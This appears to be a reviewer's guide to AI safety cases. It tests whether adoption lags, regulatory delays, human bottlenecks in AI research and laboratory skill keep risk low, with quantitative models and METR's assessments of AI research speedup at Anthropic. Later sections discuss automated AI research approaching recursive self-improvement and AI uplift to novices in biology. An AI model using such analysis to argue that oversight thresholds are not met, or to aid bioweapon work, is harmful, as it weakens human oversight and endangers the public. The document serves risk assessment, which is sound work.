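|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 25% in autumn 2026 | How much each firm uses it, and use by staff that the person answering doesn't know about |
| Share of workers at firms using AI (Atlanta Fed) | 78% in November 2025 | Whether those workers use it themselves |
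| Share of businesses paying for AI (FRED Blog) | More than half in September 2026 | Free tools, and whether anyone opens the paid ones |
| Share of workers using generative AI in the past week (FRED Blog) | 39.2% in spring 2026 | The importance of the task |
| Share of working hours assisted (FRED Blog) | 6.3% in spring 2026 | Work that AI agents do while no worker is present |

The last omission will become more serious as people hand over longer jobs to AI agents. If a worker spends two minutes setting a task and an agent works on it all night, a survey of workers' hours may record only the two minutes.

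Even so, the figures put some limits on the delay. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, a quarter of US firms report any use of AI. For deep use, such as AI assisting half of all working hours, the survey shows only that the delay is more than three and a half years.

### Large gains in coding and small gains in finished software

Programmers took up AI early, so their work shows how much delay remains after adoption. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. They matched each new AI user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because many developers with no recorded AI use in the same year could have been using it privately.

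The coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by about 40%. Later agents, which edit several files while the programmer watches, brought the total increase to 140%. The newest agents, which work alone until they finish a task, brought it to 180%.

But the gains shrank at each later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions people can install. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

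Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. They estimate how easily extra code can replace this human effort, using a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. Their estimate is 0.25, which means that it replaces very little. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, output there grows by a factor of

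[*θ* × *A*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input from the earlier stage rises by 1%. Take *θ* to be one half. Twice as much code then raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

This limit lasts only while people do the later stages of the work. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%. The agents that followed take on more of those stages, and they brought the increase to 30%. Demirer and colleagues expect the limit to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages.

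They also warn that their data leave out software that companies build for themselves, that they can judge quality only indirectly, and that the results may not apply to other kinds of work. A reviewer concerned with misuse should add that the 30% figure is little guide to how fast AI-assisted hacking can grow, because a criminal doesn't need to publish a release before breaking into a computer.

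### How long medical devices wait for approval

Approval times are easier to measure than adoption, because an agency records when each application arrives and when it decides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two main routes for medical devices. Premarket approval covers the riskiest ones, such as artificial heart valves. 510(k) clearance, the quicker route, is for devices that closely resemble one already on the market.

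In the first half of 2026, FDA premarket approval took an average of nearly 599 days, up from about 402 the year before, according to MedTech Dive. A 510(k) clearance took about 156 days, up seven or eight days. MedTech Dive also reports the FDA's goals, which are 285 days for premarket approval and 128 days for a 510(k) clearance, with the 510(k) goal falling to 112 days by 2032.

The agency approved only 23 devices by this route, and a few outliers raised the average to 599 days, so the jump does not mean that a typical device waited half a year longer. If 20 of the 23 had taken 402 days each, three devices averaging a little over five years would have been enough to raise the average to 599. With so few cases, the median is a better measure of the typical wait than the mean.

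The quicker route, 510(k) clearance, has enough cases for a useful average, but review times vary widely. *FDA 510(k) Clearances* (2026), a tabulation of the agency's files, reports an average of 151 days for 2026, with individual reviews taking from 1 to 715 days. A safety argument that needs every device to wait five months would fail because some devices are cleared much sooner.

The length of a single review can also be measured in two ways. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a consultancy's guide to the FDA's targets, distinguishes "FDA days", which exclude the time a company spends answering questions, from total days, which include it. The FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k) applications within 90 FDA days. Neither measure includes the years a company may spend on development and trials before it applies, or the months a hospital may take to buy the device afterwards.

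AI could shorten both the FDA's work on a review and the time companies take to reply. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in 2025, but average times then rose on both routes, so these figures don't show that it has made approval faster. Outliers or slow replies from companies could hide a small improvement, though. Even a large improvement inside the agency would have a limited effect. If the agency accounted for 90 of the 156 days and AI halved its part, the total would fall to 111 days. For the total to fall much further, companies would have to reply faster too, and they can use AI to prepare their replies.

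### How long the EU's high-risk rules have taken

A reviewer measuring how long a law takes has to separate the time spent agreeing on the text from the time before its duties apply. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it, and its duties have been phased in since then, according to the law firm Cooley. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and duties for high-risk systems built into products a year later.

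The EU postponed both sets of duties shortly before the first deadline. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The wait after the Act's entry into force has therefore grown from 24 months to 40 for the first group and from 36 to 48 for the second. One reason was that the technical standards and guidelines companies needed were not ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

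The amendment took only about eight months to make. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the final regulation is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines. New duties can also take effect within months. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the same regulation's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, just over four months after publication.

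No single figure for "EU regulatory lag" would describe both the ban and the high-risk duties. The legal dates also leave out the time authorities need to start enforcing a duty and companies need to comply. A longer device review keeps a product off the market, but a postponed duty does not. Employers can use hiring software for 16 more months without meeting the duty.

### Calculating how fast a delay shrinks

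A delay measured today may be shorter by the time a safety case depends on it. This shortening is called erosion. A simple way to estimate it is to assume that the delay halves at regular intervals:

*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *L*₀ is today's delay, *h* is the time it takes to halve, and *L*(*t*) is the delay for a new capability that appears *t* months from now.

If criminals need 24 months to turn an AI capability that appears today into widespread fraud, and banks need 9 months from its appearance to build a defence, banks have 15 months to spare. If the criminals' delay halves every 12 months, they will need only 12 months to exploit a capability that appears a year from now, which leaves banks 3 months to spare.

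To find when the margin runs out, set *L*(*t*) equal to 9 and solve for *t*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(*L*₀ ÷ 9) = 12 × log₂(24 ÷ 9) ≈ 17 months

If the capability appears within about the next 17 months, the banks can start their defence then and still finish before the delay ends. If it appears later, they will need to start beforehand to finish in time.

The answer changes in proportion to *h*.

| Time in which the delay halves | Delay one year from now | How long a 9-month defence still fits |
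|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 24 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 36 months | 19 months | 51 months |

An error in *h* can matter more than an error in today's delay. If the true delay today were 48 months instead of 24, the defence would fit for 29 months instead of 17. If the delay were still 24 months but *h* were 24 months instead of 12, the defence would fit for 34 months.

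The formula can overstate how long the defence will remain viable, because it treats each delay as fixed once it has begun. Whatever speeds up future criminals may also speed up those who have already started. If the pace of their remaining work doubles every 12 months, a delay that would last 24 months at today's pace will end after about 15. The 9-month defence will then fit within the delay for only about 12 more months.

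The value of *h* is often a guess, as EU figures on business use of AI illustrate. The share of firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, according to The Sofia Globe. At that rate, the share would have taken about 27 years to double. It then rose to 20% by 2025, a doubling time of about 18 months. An analyst who had extended the earlier trend would have overestimated the doubling time by a factor of 18. These are doubling times for use, so converting them into halving times for a delay requires a further assumption.

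Small samples make it harder to estimate how fast adoption delays shrink. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026) gives quarterly figures by occupation. In the sciences, the assisted share of hours rose from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to 10.1% in the second. In farming, fishing and forestry, the shares over the same five quarters were 12.9%, 1.1%, 7.9%, 1.1% and 4.9%. Depending on the quarters chosen, use could appear to collapse or to grow more than fourfold in three months.

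Measurement error in the delays themselves has a similar effect. If a delay was 30 months two years ago and is 24 months now, *h* is about 75 months. But if each measurement could be off by 3 months, *h* could be as low as 37 months, or the delay might not be shrinking at all. Some delays grow, as the FDA's average review times did in 2026, and the formula does not apply to them. A reviewer should ask for the result at several values of *h*, and for the evidence behind any value the safety case depends on.

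### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

A delay can also collapse without first shrinking steadily. In a bank run, many customers rush to withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail. The time the withdrawals take gives the bank and its regulators a chance to find cash or a buyer. During the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors feared that Citibank could lose 2% of its deposits a day, according to Rose (2023), in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*.

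On 9 March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, as Fortune (2023) reported from a regulatory filing. The bank ended the day with a cash balance of minus $958 million. Rose calculates that it lost 25% of its deposits that day and that another 62% was due to leave the next day, but regulators closed the bank first.

Rose compares this with earlier runs. The last column below assumes that each bank lost its deposits at a steady rate.

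| Bank | Year | Deposits or funding lost | Time taken | Time to lose 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 30% | 10 days | 3.3 days |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 10.1% | 16 days | 16 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 25% | 1 day | 0.4 days |

Axios' *The largest bank run in history* (2023) puts the Washington Mutual run at $16.7 billion over 10 days. Measured in dollars per day, Silicon Valley Bank's outflow was about 25 times as fast, or about 40 times as fast using Rose's figure of 16 days for Washington Mutual. With either figure, a trend drawn through the 1984 and 2008 runs would have suggested that large bank runs were getting slower.

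GARP (2024), an association of risk managers, reported that Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, discussed the run in a 2024 speech about the risks of "faster, always on, real-time money flows". Rose thinks faster technology explains only part of the change. Large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s, and an official described the 1984 run as "lightning fast". Phones and online banking probably saved smaller depositors a few hours, or a day or two.

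Rose finds the close connections among the bank's customers most unusual. Many were technology companies with the same venture capital investors, who reportedly advised them to withdraw. The customers also messaged one another during the run. Insurance covered only 6% of the bank's deposits, compared with 74% at Washington Mutual. Someone tracking only the speed of payment systems could have missed the danger, so Rose suggests that supervisors gather information on how likely a bank's depositors are to act alike.

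AI adoption could speed up even if the models stayed the same. Hospitals are slow to adopt AI partly because each one makes its own decision. If a third of a country's hospitals buy their record-keeping software from the same company, that company could give them all an AI feature in one update. A reviewer who relies on slow adoption by hospitals should find out how many of them share a supplier, and whether that supplier can switch on new features without asking them.

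## Testing whether human bottlenecks in AI research still hold

Delays can also shrink inside the companies that develop AI. Sample argument A relies on one such delay: "People still direct AI research, so the risk from automated research is low." The conclusion follows only if the need for human direction still keeps the research slow. AI can make research faster without replacing anyone, by speeding up the work between human decisions.

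### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. For 80 of those days, the team does work that AI can do ten times as fast, such as writing and debugging code. For the other 20, people decide what to try and interpret the results. With AI, the 80 days shrink to 8 and the 20 don't change. The project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

If *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is the number of times faster that share becomes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

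1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The maximum speedup is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), which the project would reach if AI did its share instantly.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does that share 10 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The ceiling is argument A's strongest point. If people must do a fifth of the work at their old pace, even a perfect model can't make the project more than five times as fast. But that limit holds only while AI's share of the work stays at 80%. If AI takes on another 15% of the work, the speed-up nearly doubles, even if AI gets no faster at the tasks it already did.

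That share has probably been growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots from 2023 to 2025, then using agents that edited whole files, and now using agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It also reports that the length of task models can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months for a set of mostly software tasks. Neither figure measures *f* directly, but both make it risky to assume that *f* will stay constant.

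People direct the research in every row of the table. AI could double the pace by doing 56% of the work ten times as fast, while people did the rest as before. People might also feel more like a bottleneck than before. In the 100-day project, human decisions took up 20 of the 100 days before AI and take up 20 of the 28 days afterwards. A researcher who says "everything is waiting for us now" could be working in a laboratory that has more than tripled its speed.

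The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, but researchers change how they spend their time. According to METR, Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In an analysis for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considers what that implies for research as a whole. If code is of little use without other work, such as planning experiments, then researchers moved much of their time to that work, and coding must have become at least 23 times as fast for code output to still rise eightfold. Alternatively, coding may have sped up less, but extra code is valuable enough for researchers to keep producing more of it. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic achieves. The argument depends on standard economic assumptions and on merged code being a fair measure of useful code.

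### When chips are the limit

Research also needs computing power. Somebody who thinks of a better training method has to test it on a model, so ten times as many ideas won't produce ten times as many results if the laboratory has the same number of chips.

A second model allows for this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

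software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI, compute is the computing power available for experiments, and software progress is improvement in the methods for building AI models. Progress becomes ten times as fast if labour and compute both grow tenfold, but only about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55) if labour grows tenfold and compute stays fixed. With compute still fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about 12.6 times as fast. This model has no ceiling on speed, but each further increase in speed takes a larger increase in labour.

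A shortage of chips differs from a human bottleneck because a developer can order more chips or reassign some that serve its customers. Someone who defends argument A by saying that research will have to wait for computing power has therefore changed the argument. It no longer depends on people directing the research, and now needs evidence about the supply and use of chips.

Economists who expect lasting bottlenecks think labour is a poorer substitute for compute than Greenblatt's model assumes. Their reasoning goes back to William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many people and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. As other work becomes more productive, activities that cannot speed up account for a growing share of costs and hold back overall growth. In AI research, experiments could be the activity that doesn't speed up. In a note to *Updates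 from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the AI forecaster Tom Davidson describes the strong version of this view, in which the other input to research will hold progress back if only one starts growing faster.

The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for code and human effort, can express how strong this effect is. If labour grows by a factor of *L* while compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of

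[0.55 × *L*^*r* + 0.45]^(1/*r*)

where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ* and *σ* is the elasticity. As *σ* approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 times as fast | 24 |
| 1 | 3.5 times as fast | None |

An economist who thinks the elasticity is 0.25 can therefore accept that AI has made researchers ten times as productive and still expect progress to be only 30% faster. If the elasticity is 0.8, the same tenfold increase triples the pace of progress, which can still rise much further before reaching its ceiling.

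The elasticity may be low because some methods show their value only in very large models, so researchers cannot discover them with small experiments. But better researchers can get more out of the same chips, for example by dropping weak ideas before testing them or stopping failing runs early. The elasticity may also change as AI improves, so an estimate from past research may not hold for long.

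### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic made a version of argument A in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It inferred this from the finding that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff.

In May, the independent evaluator METR reviewed this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer in the staff survey was "under 50%", so people who would have said 2% or 45% had to give the same answer. Five respondents had first given a different answer. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

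The sample was small as well. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot replace a researcher, up to about 17% of the staff could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still measure opinion, and people judge their own gains from AI badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

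The wording of a question also matters. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it asked how much more value they created with AI, because asking about speed can give a different answer. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour that would otherwise have taken days. That saves a lot of time on the task, but the researcher might never have built the display without AI, and it may not be worth days of work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a related complaint about a later Anthropic survey, asking what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

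Even if Anthropic had fixed all these problems, it could still have drawn the wrong conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In the first model, if AI does 95% of the work ten times as fast, research runs almost seven times as fast, yet every employee can truthfully answer that the AI can't do the whole job.

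METR accepted that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report, and said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. In the months after the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research on its own in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of those fields. The lack of reports is some evidence when many outsiders use the model. It would be much weaker evidence if only the developer had the model, since a developer has commercial reasons to keep quiet about such a success.

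### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were by then writing a "large majority" of the code for its products and internal systems. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before, in the view of the blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was that its best tests of research tasks had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

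The report therefore relied more on estimates of the pace of research. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speedup of more than two times seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

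The wording mattered because Anthropic's scaling policy set its threshold at a doubling of the pace. An estimate of 1.97 can show that the pace is below two only if it is accurate to within about 1.5%, and no estimate of research speed is nearly that accurate. Readers of the public version would have thought the company was below its threshold, although the private version made clear that it might not be.

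In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a research programme can double its speed before it produces anything that could cause a catastrophe, and an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. But once the pace has doubled, slow research can no longer justify the claim that the risk is low.

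### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether the human bottleneck still holds is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It did not try the company's unreleased models itself.

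Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

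| Analysis | Speed after October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects what the public data can establish, and at 1.1 the human bottleneck has barely changed.

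METR offers two possible explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. METR based its judgement more on evidence it could not publish than on the index.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive.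 He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The redactions affect the question of bottlenecks most. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR looked for or whether it expected any of them to slow research later. A safety case could cite the finding as the opinion of a well-placed evaluator, but its readers could not check it.

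METR found that people were still doing essential work. AI mostly helped them and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more ideas. In this account, researchers still choose the experiments but no longer need a day or two to code each one.

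In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The twelvefold figure and METR's twofold estimate could still both be right, because they measure different things. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

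Cotra starts from capabilities that are improving twice as fast overall. That improvement comes from both better methods and larger training runs, so the methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour must increase by the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times as much labour, with wide uncertainty.

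The result depends heavily on the starting figure. METR's range for the speed-up in software progress runs from 1.3 to 3 times. With compute fixed, under Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to grow by a factor of about 1.6 to produce the lowest speed-up and about 7.4 to produce the highest. METR's evidence is therefore compatible both with AI giving researchers moderate help and with AI transforming their work.

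METR's estimate of a speed-up of about two times is well above what some forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, a safety case that relied on Greenblatt's forecast would have overestimated how long the human bottleneck would last.

### AI or computing power?

METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration.

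Davidson takes the result as evidence against the strongest bottleneck view. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

- Better models supply more research labour.
- More labour increases the total research effort.
- More effort produces better models.

The argument about compute concerns the second step. According to Davidson, progress roughly doubled after labour had grown quickly, even though growth in compute had not accelerated. If compute had been a tight limit, the extra labour would have made little difference. The table of elasticities supports him in the extreme case, an elasticity of 0.25, where no amount of labour could have raised progress by more than 31%.

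Davidson does not think this settles the matter. He says limits on compute could still take effect later, which he had always considered the most plausible version of the economists' case. In the formula, an elasticity of 1 means that labour has to grow only about 3.5-fold to double the pace, and the pace can keep rising after that. With an elasticity of 0.5, labour has to grow 11-fold, and the pace is then already close to its ceiling of 2.2 times the original. An outsider who knows only that the pace has doubled can't tell these cases apart, and so can't rule out a later limit. The employees' figure of 12 fits the second case slightly better, but it is far too imprecise to settle which is right.

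Tadepalli questions the premise that only labour grew faster. If AI makes researchers more productive, he argues, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if AI doubles research labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, the pace rises by a further factor of 1.37, which doubles it overall.

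Dividing the credit in proportion to the exponents gives 55% to labour and 45% to compute. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same way leaves 44% for AI's own contribution and gives 36% to research compute. Tadepalli's main conclusion is that AI's share falls below half.

METR's finding about training compute does not refute this, because a company can enlarge its training runs at the usual rate while giving its researchers many more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so, Davidson's inference is weaker. Progress doubles when labour and compute both double, whatever the elasticity, so doubled progress would not be evidence against even the strongest bottleneck view.

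Tadepalli's argument also has a gap, because it infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do. Chips are expensive, and each one used for an experiment is unavailable for training or for customers. The company may have added much less research compute than the model recommends, in which case more of the credit goes back to AI. The allocation figures that would show this are not public. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, but it dropped the plan midway, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how the company allocates compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents. If those figures separated experiments from other uses over several years, they could largely settle the dispute.

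Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic bought or moved the extra chips because AI had made them worth having. If so, AI is also responsible for the chips' part of the gain. But without the chips, AI's help would have achieved less. Someone asking whether AI has loosened the human bottleneck can count the gains from both, but a government deciding how to slow research down needs to know the chips' contribution separately. Tadepalli thinks the result favours rules that restrict research compute.

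Argument A fails under either answer. Whether AI produced most of the gain or the chips produced much of it, the people directing the research did not keep it slow. If the chips produced much of it, the company could also get round the limit that mattered by spending money. Davidson also points out that progress could become two to three times as fast once AI fully automates AI research, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that. He thinks society could not handle even that increase.

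### Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold

Cotra summarises a threshold in the scaling policy that Anthropic put into effect in July 2026. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

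METR's results do not clearly meet either condition. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate during part of that period, recent progress could be twice the average without being twice the fastest rate. Tadepalli's objection applies directly to the second condition. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. If AI supplied 44%, it would have raised the pace to 1.44 times the old rate. Cotra nevertheless concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

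At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month.

The company said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base this on observations of current models. The policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough. But it means Anthropic did not endorse METR's estimate that the pace had already doubled, and outsiders cannot test Anthropic's statement against the performance of any model they can use.

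A forecast is a sensible basis for an early warning, because waiting until a doubling is certain would use up time the company needs to prepare safeguards. Relying on a forecast also reverses Anthropic's reasoning in February, when it inferred that the risk was very low from what its current model could not do. In November, its current models still could not do the most important research on their own, but it declared the threshold met because of where it expected the research to go next.

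## Testing laboratory skill as a barrier to biological weapons

Argument B, "A novice with a chatbot still lacks laboratory skill," depends on how hard it is to work with living material, which can die, become contaminated or behave differently from one day to the next. If learning to handle it takes years of practice, even a model that scores well on written biology tests does little to help an untrained attacker.

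Scholars call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, and no recipe fully explains how. A biologist may notice that cells look unhealthy, or guess which of twenty steps made an experiment fail.

### Evidence from past weapons programmes

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, makes the historical case for this barrier. It compares the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller efforts in Iraq, in South Africa and by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Teams that had worked together for years held much of the necessary knowledge, and it was hard to pass on. When Soviet officials moved production of one weapon to a new plant, written instructions were not enough, and experienced staff had to help rework the process. Aum Shinrikyo had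 money, equipment and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. Secrecy made learning harder, because people could not discuss failed experiments with outside colleagues.

The main Soviet organisation had 30,000 to 40,000 staff, according to *Bioweapons*, an online research summary. That number reflects how much a superpower was willing to spend, but it doesn't establish the minimum number of people needed to do the work.

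There have been few such programmes, and they failed or struggled for several reasons at once, including bad management, poor materials and lack of skill. They also came before AI, which could ease the problem of secrecy because somebody working alone can ask a chatbot why an experiment failed without alerting a colleague. Anthropic has described advanced models as a possible source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge".

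Materials and equipment are barriers too, and a reviewer should ask for separate evidence about each.

### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the best direct test of argument B in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

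The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no teacher. They received goals without instructions and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks, which used harmless materials to represent the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group completed them, compared with five in the internet group. Both numbers were far below what anyone had expected.

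| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, success rate assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, success rate forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual success rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (one of the core tasks), actual success rate | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI affected the main outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

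Partial progress is more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in success at growing cells was just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

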